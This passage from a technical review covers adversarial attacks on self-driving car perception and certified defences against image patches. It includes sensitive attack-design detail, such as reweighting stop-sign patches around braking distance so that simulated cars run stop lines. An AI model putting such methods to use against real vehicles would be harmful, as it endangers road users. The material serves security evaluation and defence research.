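*CARLA-GEAR* (Nesti, Rossolini and colleagues, 2024) presents a tool that generates such scenes in the CARLA simulator. The user chooses a billboard or the back of a truck as the surface for a patch. The tool then places the camera car at random positions within set limits, adds random traffic and saves the images. Because the scene is simulated, the tool can also compute the correct answer for each image, whether the task is labelling every pixel, finding objects in two or three dimensions, or estimating distance. To design a patch, the user collects images of the empty surface, then runs a white-box attack on them. The paper compares four defences that try to detect or mask patches, and finds that defences can perform differently in simulated driving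 scenes than on ordinary photographs. A good result on ordinary photographs is therefore weak evidence that a defence will work on a road.

Hingun, Sitawarin and colleagues (2022), in *REAP*, kept real photographs and simulated only the patch. The benchmark contains 14,651 traffic signs in 8,433 street images from around the world. For each sign, software fits a polygon or an ellipse to the outline and picks reference points on it. From these points it calculates how a flat patch would look at the sign's angle and distance. It then adjusts the patch $P$ to the light:

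$$P_{\text{relit}}=\alpha P+\beta,$$

where $\alpha$ sets the contrast and $\beta$ the brightness. The software estimates both by comparing the light and dark pixels of the photographed sign with those of a standard picture of it. The researchers checked the results by eye and corrected mistakes by hand.

To test the rendering, they photographed 11 real signs in four settings, each with and without a printed patch. They rendered the patch into the 44 photographs without one and compared the results with the 44 photographs of the real patch. Rendering the patch in full perspective reduced the average error in the position of its corners by about a third, compared with only moving and resizing it. This comparison measures how similar the pictures are, but it doesn't show that a detector responds to both in the same way. Yuan and Zhang tested the detector's response directly in their rebuilt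 scenes.

The team ran existing patch attacks against three detectors. The attacks failed on most images, although such attacks often succeed nearly 100% of the time on simpler benchmarks. Success on synthetic versions of the benchmark also predicted success on the full one poorly, and the realistic lighting and placement of the patch made the most difference. Detectors trained on attacked images resisted the attacks almost completely and lost only a little accuracy on ordinary images.

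Hingun and colleagues conclude that patches may be less of a threat than people had believed. This is fair for the attacks they ran, averaged over thousands of signs. But an attacker needs only one sign where the patch works and can try several before choosing. Their success rates also come from attacks that existed when they built the benchmark, so a stronger attack could succeed more often on the same photographs.

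### How far simulated results carry over

In these studies, attacks usually became weaker as the tests became more realistic. The steering errors in the DeepBillboard experiment were smaller on the road, and patches were less effective on REAP's photographs than on simpler images. In *Evaluating the Robustness of Semantic Segmentation for Autonomous Driving* (2022), Nesti and colleagues printed a billboard with a patch designed to confuse a network that labels every pixel, and tested the billboard in an outdoor driving scene. They found such attacks "notably less effective in the real world" and questioned their practical relevance.

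Simulation can also underestimate the danger of an attack. An attack designed in a simulator is fitted to the simulator's colours and textures, so it will probably work less well outside it. The attacker can avoid part of that loss by designing the attack on photographs of the actual sign. A tester who searches only in simulation may miss a failure that depends on some property of real cameras, and may reject a car for a failure that no real camera would produce.

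Two studies from 2026 used real vehicles. In *Real-Time Evaluation of Autonomous Systems under Adversarial Attacks*, Mohan, Xie and colleagues (2026) installed three kinds of path-predicting network in an Audi Q8 with lidar and six cameras. The networks predicted the car's path from live data at three intersections but did not control the car. Without an attack, the predicted end point was less than 10 cm from the true one. Under PGD, the iterative attack described earlier, the error reached almost 8 m.

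Real sensor data didn't protect these networks. But the attack changed the 97 numbers that the perception software passes to the network, not any object in the street. These numbers include the car's speed, the curvature of the lane and the positions of up to ten nearby road users. Each could change by up to 0.05, whatever it represented. For a position in metres, that is 5 cm. If curvature is in the usual unit of 1/m, the same change could turn a straight road into a bend with a radius of 20 m. Nobody has demonstrated that a sticker or poster could produce such a combination of changes.

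*Experimental Evaluation of Security Attacks on Self-Driving Car Platforms* (Nguyen, Lee and Husain, 2026) tested attacks in a closed loop, with the network's output turning the wheels. The vehicles were small research cars travelling at 1 to 2 metres a second. Each run lasted 13 seconds, with the attack starting after five. Four of the five classes of attack tampered with software or data, and the fifth used a projector to cast false lane lines on the floor. The projected lines caused large steering deviations without slowing the computer down. This is direct evidence that a physical perturbation can pass through a real lens and change a vehicle's movement. It is little evidence of how a car with several sensors would behave at 13 metres a second, because the small cars had one camera and no defences, and ran in controlled, indoor-style light.

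The Audi study used a realistic vehicle, while the tests on small cars used a realistic attack. Neither included a comparison with simulations of the same runs, so testers can't use them to estimate how much to discount simulated success rates.

Mixed platforms are a compromise between simulation and physical testing. In the platform built by Cui and colleagues, a real car drives on a test track among real and virtual road users. If the car copes well, the software makes the surrounding traffic more aggressive. The platform also compares its results with fully real runs and replaces virtual elements with physical ones where the match is poor. This is a sensible way to use a limited number of physical trials, but it is better suited to testing how a car handles traffic than how it handles stickers on signs. The test car receives the positions of virtual vehicles as data, bypassing the camera,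 but a test of a doctored sign depends on what the camera records.

If an object fools a simulated car, that is a reason to build it and test it physically. Testers should also print some of the patterns that did not fool the simulated car, because otherwise they will never learn how often the simulator misses a real attack. In either kind of test, misreading a frame does not necessarily lead to a dangerous manoeuvre. *Attacking Autonomous Driving Agents with Adversarial Machine Learning* found in the CARLA simulator that the other modules in a driving system can change the outcome.

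### What an unsuccessful search is worth

As with digital attacks, one failure proves that a car can fail, but testers can't rule out failure just because a search finds none. A single failure also doesn't establish how often the attack works. To estimate that, testers have to repeat the run under varied conditions.

Failing to find a successful attack is weaker evidence of safety if the tester searched poorly. At one intersection in the Audi experiment, a one-step attack on the simplest network produced an error of 1.92 m at the end of the predicted path. An attack using ten smaller steps, within the same limit of 0.05, produced an error of 7.99 m. A tester who accepted errors of up to 3 m would have passed the network after the one-step attack and failed the same network after the ten-step attack.

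Patch searches are particularly easy to do badly. *ImageNet-Patch* notes that optimising a patch takes a lot of computing and careful tuning, and that poor tuning can make a robustness evaluation misleading. It offers a set of ready-made patches, designed to work across different models, as a faster approximate test. If a model fails this test, it has a weakness that an attacker could exploit without running a search. Passing is weaker evidence of robustness, because the patches were designed for other models and one designed for the model being tested would be much harder to resist.

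The zero-failure bound also doesn't apply to a directed search that finds no failures. The bound requires random draws from a stated mix of cases, but each attempt in a directed search depends on the ones before it, and all of them may fall within the same small group of similar patterns. So 10,000 attempts without a failure don't limit the failure rate to 0.03%, as the $3/n$ rule would for 10,000 random draws.

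The tester can instead report which alterations the search allowed, what access it had to the model, how many attempts it made from how many starting points, and under which viewing conditions. It also helps to run the same search on a system with a known weakness. If the search misses a planted failure, as the baseline PGD search did in the verification competition, then finding no failures in a car provides little reassurance.

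## From a misread frame to an unsafe manoeuvre

A car can stop correctly at a sign that its detector missed in dozens of frames. The detector produces a result for every frame, perhaps 30 times a second, but the car only has to start braking once. Whether an error in one component makes the whole system fail depends on when the error occurs and how the rest of the software handles it.

With the settings of Baidu's Apollo platform, for example, the tracker starts following an object after four detections in a row and drops it after six misses in a row. Suppose an attack hides a stop sign in 60% of frames, at random, during the 22 frames that a car at 30 mph records before it has to brake. If the tracker is already following the sign, there is a 68% chance that it keeps the sign through all 22 frames. If the attack works from the moment the sign comes into range, the tracker has only a 28%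 chance of picking the sign up in time. So at the same 60% success rate, whether the car usually stops depends on whether the tracker was following the sign before the attack began.

### Hidden at the wrong distance

In 2023, Wang, Luo and colleagues were the first to measure whether published attacks on stop signs change what a car does. They printed full-size signs using three existing methods: RP2, the method from *Seeing isn't Believing* (SIB), and FTE, a 2022 method. They filmed each sign in nine distance bands, as they had the unaltered sign, and measured how often a detector found it in each.

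They then put these rates into a simulator. A virtual car drove towards a stop sign, and the software deleted detections at random, at the rate measured for the car's current distance. The car made ten runs each at 25, 30 and 35 mph, and a run counted as a violation if the car crossed the stop line.

The most effective attack, RP2 against the YOLO v2 detector, hid the sign in 71.2% of cases on average. The other four pairs of attack and detector ranged from 5.2% to 53.3%. None of the five caused a violation at speeds where the car reliably stopped for an ordinary sign.

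The 71.2% hiding rate for the altered sign overstates the attack's effect because it averages all nine distance bands, and YOLO v2 never detected even the unaltered sign in the five bands beyond 20 m. By the same calculation, the unaltered sign was "hidden" in 66% of cases. A car at 25 mph needs about 10 m to brake, so the bands between 10 and 20 m matter most. In those bands, YOLO v2 detected the altered sign slightly more often than the unaltered one.

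SIB made YOLO v3 miss the sign in many more frames, but at too great a distance to keep the car from stopping in time. Between 20 and 25 m, it cut detection from 80.1% of frames to 38.2%. Between 15 and 20 m, the detector still found the sign in 90.4% of frames, so the tracker was following the sign before a car at 30 mph reached its braking distance of 15 m.

The random deletions probably made the test easier for the car than real misses would. Light and viewing angle change little from one frame to the next, so real misses tend to come in clusters, and these clusters cause a tracker to drop a sign.

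### Redesigning the attack around braking distance

Wang and Luo's team then changed how the attack software chose its training examples. As described earlier, such software averages over many distances, which it represents as sizes of the sign in the image. Earlier attacks gave every size the same weight, but an approaching car does not record all sizes equally often. A sign of width $L$ at distance $D$ appears $s = Lf/D$ pixels wide, where $f$ is the focal length in pixels. If the car starts at distance $D_0$ and travels at speed $v$ while the camera takes $\eta$ frames a second, the number of frames recorded by the time the sign reaches size $s$ is

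$$F(s)=\frac{\eta}{v}\Big(D_0-\frac{Lf}{s}\Big), \qquad\text{so}\qquad \frac{dF}{ds}=\frac{\eta L f}{v\,s^2}.$$

The sign therefore appears small in many more frames than it appears large. With the stop sign and camera from the earlier example, the car travels 6.3 m while the sign grows from 30 to 40 pixels, but only 0.36 m while it grows from 140 to 150. The camera records about 17 times as many frames in the first interval.

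As a second change, the team limited the optimisation to the critical range between the car's braking distance and the detector's maximum range. Inside the braking distance, a missed detection comes too late to matter, since the car has either begun to brake or can no longer stop at the line. Beyond the detector's range, there is no detection to prevent.

| Detector (attack) | Hidden over all distances, before and after | Hidden in the critical range, before and after | Runs with a violation after the redesign |
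|---|---|---|---|
| YOLO v2 (RP2) | 71.2%, 87.8% | 33.1%, 84.6% | 100% at 25 mph |
| YOLO v3 (FTE) | 53.3%, 70.4% | 33.8%, 65.6% | 40% at 25 mph, 100% at 30 mph |
| YOLO v5 (FTE) | 41.0%, 62.3% | 26.6%, 57.4% | 10% at 25 mph, 80% at 30 mph, 100% at 35 mph |

The table leaves out speeds at which the car also failed to stop for an ordinary sign. At 25 mph, the attack on YOLO v5 needed a further adjustment to cause any violations. Across the six listed cases, the violation rate rose from zero to about 70%, while the share of hidden signs over all distances rose by only 17 to 21 percentage points. The violation rate was 20% with the new weighting alone and 28% with the critical range alone.

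The original attacks were also more dangerous than they appeared from the first result. With YOLO v5 at 35 mph, the unmodified FTE attack caused no violations when the car could brake at 6 m/s². When the team limited braking to 3.4 m/s², which lengthens the stopping distance from about 20 m to 36 m, the same attack caused violations in 20% of runs with Apollo's tracker settings and in 50% with those of Autoware, another driving platform.

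Simulated cars failed more often with pedestrians than with stop signs. An existing attack that prints a pattern on a T-shirt led to collisions in an average of 47% of simulated runs before the redesign and 82% after it. The comparison did not include a pedestrian in an ordinary shirt, so the detectors' normal errors may have caused some of these collisions.

The results for the redesigned attacks apply to white-box attackers who know both the detector and the car's braking distance, and no car in this study drove itself towards a sign. The results still undermine the reassuring interpretation of the first experiment, because the rest of the driving software had protected the car from attacks designed without taking that software into account.

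### Rules that overrule the network

Wang and Luo's team assembled their own chain of driving software. In November 2025, *Attacking Autonomous Driving Agents with Adversarial Machine Learning* reported tests on other teams' complete programs, taken from the CARLA Leaderboard, a public competition for driving software in the CARLA simulator. The Carnegie Mellon University researchers did not change the programs or the driving scenarios.

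The three driving programs in the study use cameras but no lidar. TCP and NEAT predict waypoints, a series of points that the car should pass through, and a controller converts these into steering and speed. Rails predicts the steering, throttle and brake commands directly. The attacker knows the weights of the network that processes the images but nothing about the rest of the program, and can place a printed patch at a location the car will pass.

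The tests took place on a straight road and at a right turn in a simulated town. With no patch present, all three programs drove through both sites without error. The researchers optimised one kind of patch to stop the car and another to steer it out of its lane.

On the straight road, the stopping patch worked against all three programs. With TCP, it stopped the car in each of three repetitions, while a patch of random noise and a patch optimised without allowing for the simulated light had no effect. However, the researchers had switched off the simulator's lighting on the patch because daylight bleached its colours, and a real patch could not be shielded from sunlight in this way.

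The steering patches failed against TCP and NEAT, even though they misled the networks. On the straight road, TCP's network predicted a path to the left, towards oncoming traffic, but the program never sent a command to steer left. Both programs compare the predicted path with the next GPS point on the planned route. If the two directions differ too much, the program discards the prediction and steers towards the GPS point. When the researchers disabled this rule in TCP, the car left its lane. NEAT still made the right turn with its rule disabled, probably because its controller smooths the steering. For TCP, the researchers calculated that the GPS rule alone makes steering attacks impossible in at least 30% of locations in the town.

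The GPS rule exists to correct ordinary errors, and it protects the car only against attacks that contradict the route. The route doesn't show whether something is standing in the road, so the rule can't override an unnecessary stop. An attacker who knows the threshold may also be able to steer the car gradually, keeping the deviation below it, but the study did not test this.

Lane-centring systems, which keep a car between the painted lines, can be more exposed to attack than sign recognition. A tracker can compensate for a few missed detections of a sign, but each wrong steering command moves the car, and the next frame starts from the new position. *Dirty Road Can Attack* (Sato, Shen and colleagues, 2021) targeted lane-centring systems with a patch on the road surface. At 30 mph, a heading that is 2° off carries the car sideways at about 47 cm a second. If the car is 90 cm from the line,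 it crosses in about two seconds, which gives a driver little time to react.

According to *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs*, Tencent's Keen Security Lab found in 2019 that heavily blurring a lane line could stop a Tesla from detecting it, and that stickers on the road could make the car detect a lane that wasn't there. The lab had not shown that the stickers worked in real driving conditions.

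### Printed signs and production cars

*Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* describes an attack on a different function, the reading of speed limits. Its four authors worked at Harman, a car-electronics company, and had no access to the car's software. They trained their own classifiers on German signs and produced about 1,500 altered designs. To avoid printing them all, they displayed each one on a television, photographed the screen from 7 to 15 m away at angles of up to 45°, and ran a second classifier on the photographs.

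About 100 designs fooled the second classifier from more than 90% of the viewing positions at which it read the original sign correctly. The team picked the final set by hand, printed the signs at full size and put them up around a test track in the Negev desert. They drove the car past at 30 to 70 km/h for several laps, over several hours of changing light.

Around 40% of the printed signs fooled the car, and those that did worked on almost every lap. The team counted two outcomes as success: the car displayed the wrong speed limit, or its sign reader froze for about a minute. They counted a sign the car ignored as a failure. The signs had already passed a strict selection, so the 40% rate doesn't apply to altered signs in general, but a real attacker can make the same selection at home.

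The later study by Wang, Xie and colleagues, presented in 2025, tested more cars and made no such selection. They borrowed or rented four cars from the 2023 and 2024 model years. They listed five models (Tesla Model 3, Toyota Camry, Nissan Sentra, Mazda CX-30 and Hyundai Tucson) but did not reveal which four they had tested. They reproduced three attacks, RP2, SIB and FTE, and designed each one on two object detectors they ran themselves, YOLO v5 and Faster R-CNN. This gave them six altered stop signs and six altered 25 mph speed limit signs.

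The tests took place on the roof of an empty car park on sunny afternoons. The driver started about 50 m from the sign and drove past at 5 mph, the speed limit on the roof. A hiding attack counted as a success, whether or not the car braked, if the car's display failed to show a stop sign before the car passed it, or a speed limit sign as the car passed it.

Not every car reads both signs, so the team tested five pairings of car and sign. They tried six attacks on each pairing, making 30 combinations, and ran each combination three times. The last column of the following table relates to a separate experiment, discussed later, on whether the car stores a sign that has disappeared from view.

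| Car and sign | Attack runs | Runs in which the attack hid the sign | Car stores the sign |
|---|---|---|---|
| C1, stop sign | 18 | 0 | No |
| C2, stop sign | 18 | 6 | Yes |
| C2, speed limit | 18 | 0 | Yes |
| C3, speed limit | 18 | 0 | Yes |
| C4, speed limit | 18 | 0 | Yes |

All the cars displayed every unaltered sign. Twenty-eight of the 30 combinations had no effect in any run. The other two, RP2 designed on Faster R-CNN and SIB designed on YOLO v5, hid the stop sign from C2 in all three runs. Overall, the attacks succeeded in 6.67% of runs, compared with an average of 51.6% for transfer attacks in the papers that introduced them.

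These two percentages measure different things. The original papers mostly counted frames in which a research model missed the sign, while Wang and Xie's team counted runs in which a car failed to display it. The original figures also poorly predicted which attacks would work. FTE, which had the highest reported transfer rate (89.8%), failed in all 30 of its runs, while RP2, which had the lowest (18.9%), was one of the two attacks that succeeded.

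Three runs per combination is few, since three clean runs rule out only success rates above 63%. The team argues that a few more attempts would probably not have changed the outcomes, because each of the 30 combinations gave the same result in all three runs. This is a fair argument about the overall pattern, since some combinations would have shown mixed results if many of the attacks had worked about half the time. It is weaker for any single combination, because an attack that works half the time gives three identical results a quarter of the time.

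More runs were hard to arrange. Someone had to drive each car past the sign, circle back to the start and change the sign by hand, so a session with 14 signs took over two hours. Thirty runs for each sign would have taken at least ten hours, and the light would have changed completely.

### A sign that stays in memory

While investigating the low success rate, Wang and Xie's team found an unexpected feature, which they call spatial memorisation. They showed a parked car a roadside sign for one or three seconds, removed the sign, and drove past its former location 20, 40 or 60 seconds later. In every trial, C2, C3 and C4 still responded as if the sign were there and cleared it only after passing that location, while C1 never responded to the removed sign. Ordinary trackers keep an object for far less than 60 seconds.

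With such a memory, a hiding attack has to succeed throughout the approach, because a single successful detection is enough to store the sign. An appearing attack has to succeed only once. Let $d$ be the distance from which the detector can normally find the sign, $v$ the car's speed and $t$ the shortest time in which the software can store a sign. The approach then contains

$$m=\frac{d}{vt}$$

separate opportunities to store it. If the attack succeeds with probability $f_j$ at opportunity $j$, independently of the others, a hiding attack succeeds overall with probability $\prod_j f_j$, and an appearing attack with probability $1-\prod_j(1-f_j)$.

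Researchers usually measure success in $n$ distance bands that don't coincide with these opportunities. Wang and Xie's team therefore raise the success rate $f_i$ of each band to the power $m/n$, the number of opportunities per band:

$$\text{SysHA}=\prod_{i=1}^{n}\big(f_{\text{HA}}^{\,i}\big)^{\frac{d}{nvt}},\qquad \text{SysAA}=1-\prod_{i=1}^{n}\big(1-f_{\text{AA}}^{\,i}\big)^{\frac{d}{nvt}}.$$

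Suppose a car at 25 mph can detect a sign from 25 m away and needs a quarter of a second to store it. It covers 2.8 m in that time, so the approach divides into about nine segments. A hiding attack must work in every segment, so if it has a 90% chance in each, it succeeds overall with probability $0.9^9$, or 39%. An appearing attack needs to work in only one, so even with a 10% chance in each, it succeeds with probability $1-0.9^9$, or 61%, and is more likely to affect what the driver sees.

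Applying the formulas to measured data changes which attacks look effective. In white-box tests over 30 m, RP2 hid the sign in 56.8% of frames on average, but its estimated success against a car with this memory is 6.6%. FTE's rate falls from 47.5% to 5.2%, largely because it hid the sign in only 3.1% of frames between 15 and 20 m. The hiding version of SIB succeeded about three times as often per frame as the appearing version, but its estimated success is lower, at 45.1% compared with 87.6%.

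The estimates assume that the segments are independent and that the share of hidden frames equals the chance of getting through a whole segment. Both assumptions are doubtful. If an attack works throughout some approaches and not at all in others, for instance because of the light, the totals in the nine-segment example stay at 90% and 10%. And even when most frames in a segment are hidden, the car may still store the sign from the remaining detections.

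The memory also doesn't explain the rooftop results as well as the paper suggests. C1 has no such memory, yet none of the 18 attack runs hid the stop sign from it. The only car the attacks fooled was C2, which does have the memory. More likely, most of the attacks failed because the patterns did not transfer to the cars' detectors.

Speed also matters, and the test speeds probably favoured the cars. With a range of 30 m and a storage time of one second, a car has about 13 opportunities to store the sign at 5 mph and about two at 35 mph. An attack with a 90% chance of success at each opportunity would, by the formula, succeed in 24% of approaches at 5 mph and 82% at 35 mph. The 6.67% could therefore understate how often the same signs would succeed on a road.

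### Adding a second sensor

A common response to these attacks is that a well-designed car doesn't rely on a camera alone. If a sticker makes the camera miss an obstacle in 70% of cases and the lidar independently misses it in 1%, both miss it in only 0.7%. Wang and Luo's team expect that cross-checking with lidar would make it harder for camera attacks to affect the car's behaviour, but they don't regard it as a fundamental defence.

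The calculation holds only if the two sensors fail for unrelated reasons, and an attacker can make both fail for the same reason. A sticker changes an object's colour, which has little effect on lidar, but an object's shape affects both the camera image and the laser reflections. *Novel Vulnerability Discoveries, Measurements, and Attack Designs for Safety-Critical Autonomous Systems* (Wang, 2024) describes an attack that uses shape, which Cao, Wang and colleagues first published in 2021. The team altered the surfaces of ordinary objects, such as a traffic cone, to resemble the worn or broken objects drivers see on real roads.

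To find a suitable shape, the software has to calculate how a small change to the surface affects both detectors. A differentiable renderer does this for the camera. The calculation is harder for lidar because many lidar detectors divide space into cells and count the laser points in each. The count stays constant until a point crosses into the next cell, then jumps, so the software can't calculate which direction of movement would help. The team replaced the jump with a smooth curve that closely follows it, which let the software adjust the shape to lower detection by both sensors at once.

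The team tested the result with Apollo's driving software in a simulator. The car hit the altered cone in all 100 runs and never hit an ordinary one. The physical evidence is more limited. They scanned a full-size 3D-printed object with a lidar on a real vehicle, but tested camera and lidar together only on a miniature road, at a scale of about 1 to 7. A collision with a hollow plastic cone would do little damage unless the attacker made the cone heavy.

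A second sensor makes an attack harder but doesn't rule it out. How much it helps depends partly on how the software combines the results. If the car reacts when either sensor reports an obstacle, an attacker has to fool both to hide something, but only one to make the car brake for nothing. If the car reacts only when both sensors agree, the reverse is true.

Lidar is little help in reading signs, so a map of permanent stop signs could serve as a second source alongside the camera, but it would not cover temporary signs at roadworks. Wang and Xie's team looked for evidence that manufacturers combine the camera's sign reading with other sources and found none for 12 of the 13 brands with sign recognition.

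### Small errors that lead to a collision

In the experiments with stop signs and steering, large perception errors often had no effect on the car. But *Attacking Motion Planners Using Adversarial Perception Errors* (Sadeghi, Lord and colleagues, 2023) showed that very small errors can cause a crash.

They tested two planners in five simulated driving situations, such as overtaking a parked car and turning left across oncoming traffic. In each situation, they first checked that the system had no collisions in 100 random samples of the errors that a modern camera-and-lidar detector typically makes. Then they searched for worse errors in two stages:

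1. Remove one of the other vehicles from the planner's input for the whole run. If this causes a collision, shorten the gap step by step until the collision only just happens.
2. Restore missing detections at random, add small errors in position and direction, and keep each change that improves the detection score while still causing a collision.

Researchers widely use the detection score to compare detectors. It combines missed objects with errors in position, size and direction. In the left-turn scenario, the search found a sequence with one missed detection and 389 correct ones, whose positions were off by 6 cm on average. This sequence scored 0.98 out of 1 but still caused a collision. Most of the sequences scored higher than 99% of the real detector's results on a standard set of recorded drives.

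A score averaged over many frames gives a miss on an empty road, which hardly affects the planner, the same weight as a miss just before a turn across traffic, which does affect it. Some of the sequences also exploited the tracker by shifting a vehicle's reported position a little further each time.

These failures are rare by nature. When Sadeghi and colleagues added random changes to the sequences, most of the collisions quickly disappeared, although the detection score stayed high. They also inserted the errors directly into the planner's input, and nobody has shown that a poster or a patch could produce such a precise sequence. The results refute the idea that a high enough detection score guarantees safe driving, but they do not demonstrate an attack that someone could carry out on a road today.

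### Testing each design anew

A vehicle can behave more safely than its detector's score suggests, but it can also crash when that score is almost perfect. Testers therefore can't infer the vehicle's behaviour from the score and have to test the whole driving system, with the planner, controller and brakes in the loop.

The results of such a test apply only to the design tested. FTE's violation rate against the same detector went from zero to 50% when Wang and Luo's team changed the braking limit and the tracker settings. Whether a patch could steer TCP out of its lane depended on a single rule. A manufacturer could change any of these in a software update without altering the neural network, and a developer who wanted a smoother ride might choose gentler braking without considering adversarial stickers.

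A fair test also has to include both hiding and appearing attacks, because a feature such as sign memory protects against hiding attacks but makes appearing attacks more dangerous. The test has to run at ordinary road speeds as well.

Detector tests are still useful for deciding which whole-vehicle tests to run. Testers can measure how often the detector misses an altered sign at each distance, compare the results with the car's braking distance, and use their limited track time on the attacks that work in the critical range. They would have to repeat the comparison for a heavier vehicle with the same camera and network, because it may need to detect the sign from further away.

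## Proofs that cover a restricted set of physical attacks

Road tests and simulations cover only some of the possible cases, but for one kind of physical attack, a proof can cover them all. If the attacker can alter only a single region of the image, and that region is small enough, a defence can guarantee the correct answer whatever pattern the region contains and wherever it is. This is the best counterexample to the claim that physical attacks cannot be checked exhaustively.

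*PatchCleanser* (Xiang, Mahloujifar and Mittal, 2021) presents such a defence for image classifiers. It assumes an attacker who knows the entire defence and controls every pixel in one square. The defender knows only an upper limit on the square's size. In a typical test, the image is 224 by 224 pixels and the patch covers 2% of it, a square of about 32 by 32. That square can hold about $10^{7398}$ patterns and sit in 37,249 positions, so the set of possible attacks is far larger than the $10^{3780}$ digital variants counted earlier.

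The proof covers every pattern the camera could record inside the square, so it holds however the printer, the sunlight and the lens change the sticker's appearance.

### Hiding the patch without knowing where it is

PatchCleanser blanks out parts of the image with square masks, arranged so that at least one hides the whole patch. If the patch is $p$ pixels wide and neighbouring masks start $s$ pixels apart, each mask needs a width of

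$$m = p + s - 1.$$

With six mask positions along a 224-pixel side, $s$ is 33 and $m$ is 64. The masks start at pixels 0, 33, 66, 99, 132 and 160. A patch that starts at pixel 32 ends at pixel 63, just inside the first mask, and one that starts at pixel 33 falls inside the second. Six positions across and six down give 36 masks, each covering about 8% of the image.

The software then classifies the image in two rounds:

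1. It applies each of the 36 masks in turn. If all 36 answers agree, it returns that answer.
2. If they disagree, it takes each mask whose answer differs from the most common one and adds each of the 36 masks as a second mask. If the answer never changes, the software returns it. Otherwise it discards that answer and tries the next. If it discards them all, it returns the most common answer from the first round.

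Suppose a patch on a stop sign makes the classifier label the sign "speed limit" under 34 masks. Mask A hides the whole patch and gives "stop", while mask B hides half of it and gives "yield". A majority vote would return "speed limit". In the second round, every mask added to A still gives "stop", because A already hides the patch. Adding A to B hides the whole patch and changes "yield" to "stop", so the software rejects B's label and returns "stop".

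### Why 666 checks are enough

A tester can check in advance whether the classifier recognises the unaltered image with any one or two masks on it. There are 36 ways to apply one mask and $36\times35/2 = 630$ ways to apply two different ones, so the check takes 666 runs of the classifier. If every result is correct, the defence is guaranteed to return the correct label for every patch in the set.

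To see why, let A be a mask that hides the attacker's patch. With A in place, the attacked image is identical to the unaltered image with A in place, and the tester has already checked that image with every possible second mask. The software could return a wrong label in only three ways:

- All 36 first-round answers agree on a wrong label. This cannot happen, because A gives the correct one.
- A wrong minority answer survives the second round. This cannot happen either, because adding A changes it to the correct label.
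- The software falls back on a wrong majority answer. In that case A's correct answer was in the minority, and it would have survived the second round, so the software would already have returned it.

So 666 runs of an ordinary classifier settle more than $10^{7400}$ cases. The proof doesn't examine the network's neurons, so it also works for classifiers too large for the verifiers described earlier. If any of the 666 answers is wrong, the image gets no certificate, even if no attack works on it.

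### Accuracy and computing time

Xiang and Mahloujifar's team obtained their best results with a vision transformer, a common type of large image classifier.

| Test photographs | Patch size | Accuracy without the defence | Accuracy with the defence, no attack | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, 1,000 classes | 2% | 84.8% | 83.9% | 62.1% |
| ImageNette, 10 classes | 2% | 99.8% | 99.6% | 96.4% |
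| CIFAR-10, 10 classes | 2.4% | 99.0% | 98.7% | 89.1% |

The best earlier defence had a certified accuracy of 26.0% on ImageNet and classified only 54.6% of unattacked photographs correctly. The new defence lowers accuracy on unattacked photographs by less than one percentage point. Traffic signs might be harder than these photographs, because a mask can hide the one digit that distinguishes a limit of 30 from a limit of 80.

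The defence took an average of 672 milliseconds per ImageNet photograph on one graphics processor. A car at 30 mph travels 9 m in that time, nearly all of the 10 m it had in the earlier example before it needed to brake. A faster setting took 79 milliseconds but lowered certified accuracy to 44.3%. An attacker can also slow the software down, because each mask that gives a disagreeing prediction triggers a second round, up to a total of about 1,300 classifications. An alternative second round avoids this growth and keeps the same certified accuracy, but is slightly less accurate on ordinary images. Several processors could also share the work.

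### What changes for object detection

A detector returns a list of boxes instead of one label, and the lists may differ because one mask hides a pedestrian while another hides a cyclist. The software can't simply check whether all the lists agree, so *ObjectSeeker* (Xiang, Valtchanov and colleagues, 2022) used much larger masks and combined the results differently.

Their software draws 30 vertical and 30 horizontal lines across the image. It runs the detector on each side of every line with the other side blanked out, which makes 120 partial images. Any line that doesn't cross the patch leaves one side free of it, so the defence doesn't need to know the patch's size or shape. The software adds the boxes detected in the partial images to those from the full image. A hiding attack can remove boxes from the full image but cannot affect a partial image that doesn't contain the patch.

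The same object now appears in many boxes, and removing the duplicates could give the attacker another way to attack. The software therefore drops a box from a partial image only if a full-image box of the same class covers more than 60% of it. Suppose the dropped box has an area of 100, of which 10 lies outside the object. The full-image box must cover more than 60 of the 100, so it overlaps the object by more than 50, and the proof only requires an overlap above zero.

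The team tested the defence on KITTI, a collection of street images recorded for driving research, with cars, pedestrians and cyclists as the objects. The attacker had one square patch covering 1% of the image. With the YOLOR detector, set to find 80% of objects under normal conditions, the proof held for these shares of objects:

| Position of the patch | Objects certified |
|---|---|
| Well away from the object | 82.3% |
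| Close to the object | 48.9% |
| On the object | 10.3% |

Xiang and Valtchanov's team found that an attacker who can choose any position is as hard to defend against as one who puts the patch on the object, so 10.3% is the relevant figure for a sticker on a car or a printed T-shirt. Defense is difficult partly because a patch covering 1% of the image can completely hide a small object. In COCO, a standard collection of everyday photographs, 47.2% of objects are smaller than such a patch.

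Under this guarantee, an object counts as detected if a box of the right class overlaps any part of it, even if the box fills the whole image. A box that large shows that a pedestrian is present but not where, so the car can't use it to steer around them. The proof covers only attacks that hide objects, so an attacker can still create false boxes that make the car brake unnecessarily.

### Results from 2025 and 2026

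*CertMask* (Lyu, Lin and colleagues, 2025) reports a certified accuracy of 75.5% on ImageNet against a patch covering 2% of the image, compared with 62.1% for PatchCleanser. The defence uses only one round of masking, with masks that overlap so that six of them hide any given patch. If the predictions for the masked images disagree, the software returns a label that appears exactly six times or, if no label does, the most common one.

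That rule appears to be unsafe. Suppose the classifier answers "stop" under the six masks that hide the patch and "speed limit" under nearly all the others. If it also answers "stop" under one mask that leaves the patch visible, "stop" appears seven times and no label appears exactly six times, so the software returns "speed limit". An attacker who knows the rule can aim for this result. The paper's theorems prove that the masks cover every patch, but not that the vote selects the correct label, so the 75.5% is not yet comparable with PatchCleanser's figure. The single round is not necessarily faster either. By the paper's formula, a 32-pixel patch and the 48-pixel masks used in this test require 1,176 masked images.

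A defence can also aim only to detect an attack, without recovering the correct label. In *Toward Patch Robustness Certification and Detection for Deep Learning Systems*, Zhou, Wei and colleagues (2025) certify that the software will notice every harmful version of an image. They extend such certificates to images on which the masked answers disagree and even to images that the classifier gets wrong. Detection is easier than recovery, so more images can be certified. An earlier detection method tested by Xiang and Mahloujifar's team reached 74.3% certified accuracy on ImageNet. A warning helps if a driver can take over, but an attacker could strand a driverless taxi by triggering one at every junction.

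*PatchDEMUX* (Jacob, Xiang and Mittal, 2025) extends patch certificates to photographs containing several kinds of object. The method treats each kind as a separate yes-or-no question, such as whether the image contains a pedestrian. It can certify the answer but doesn't give the pedestrian's location, which a car also needs.

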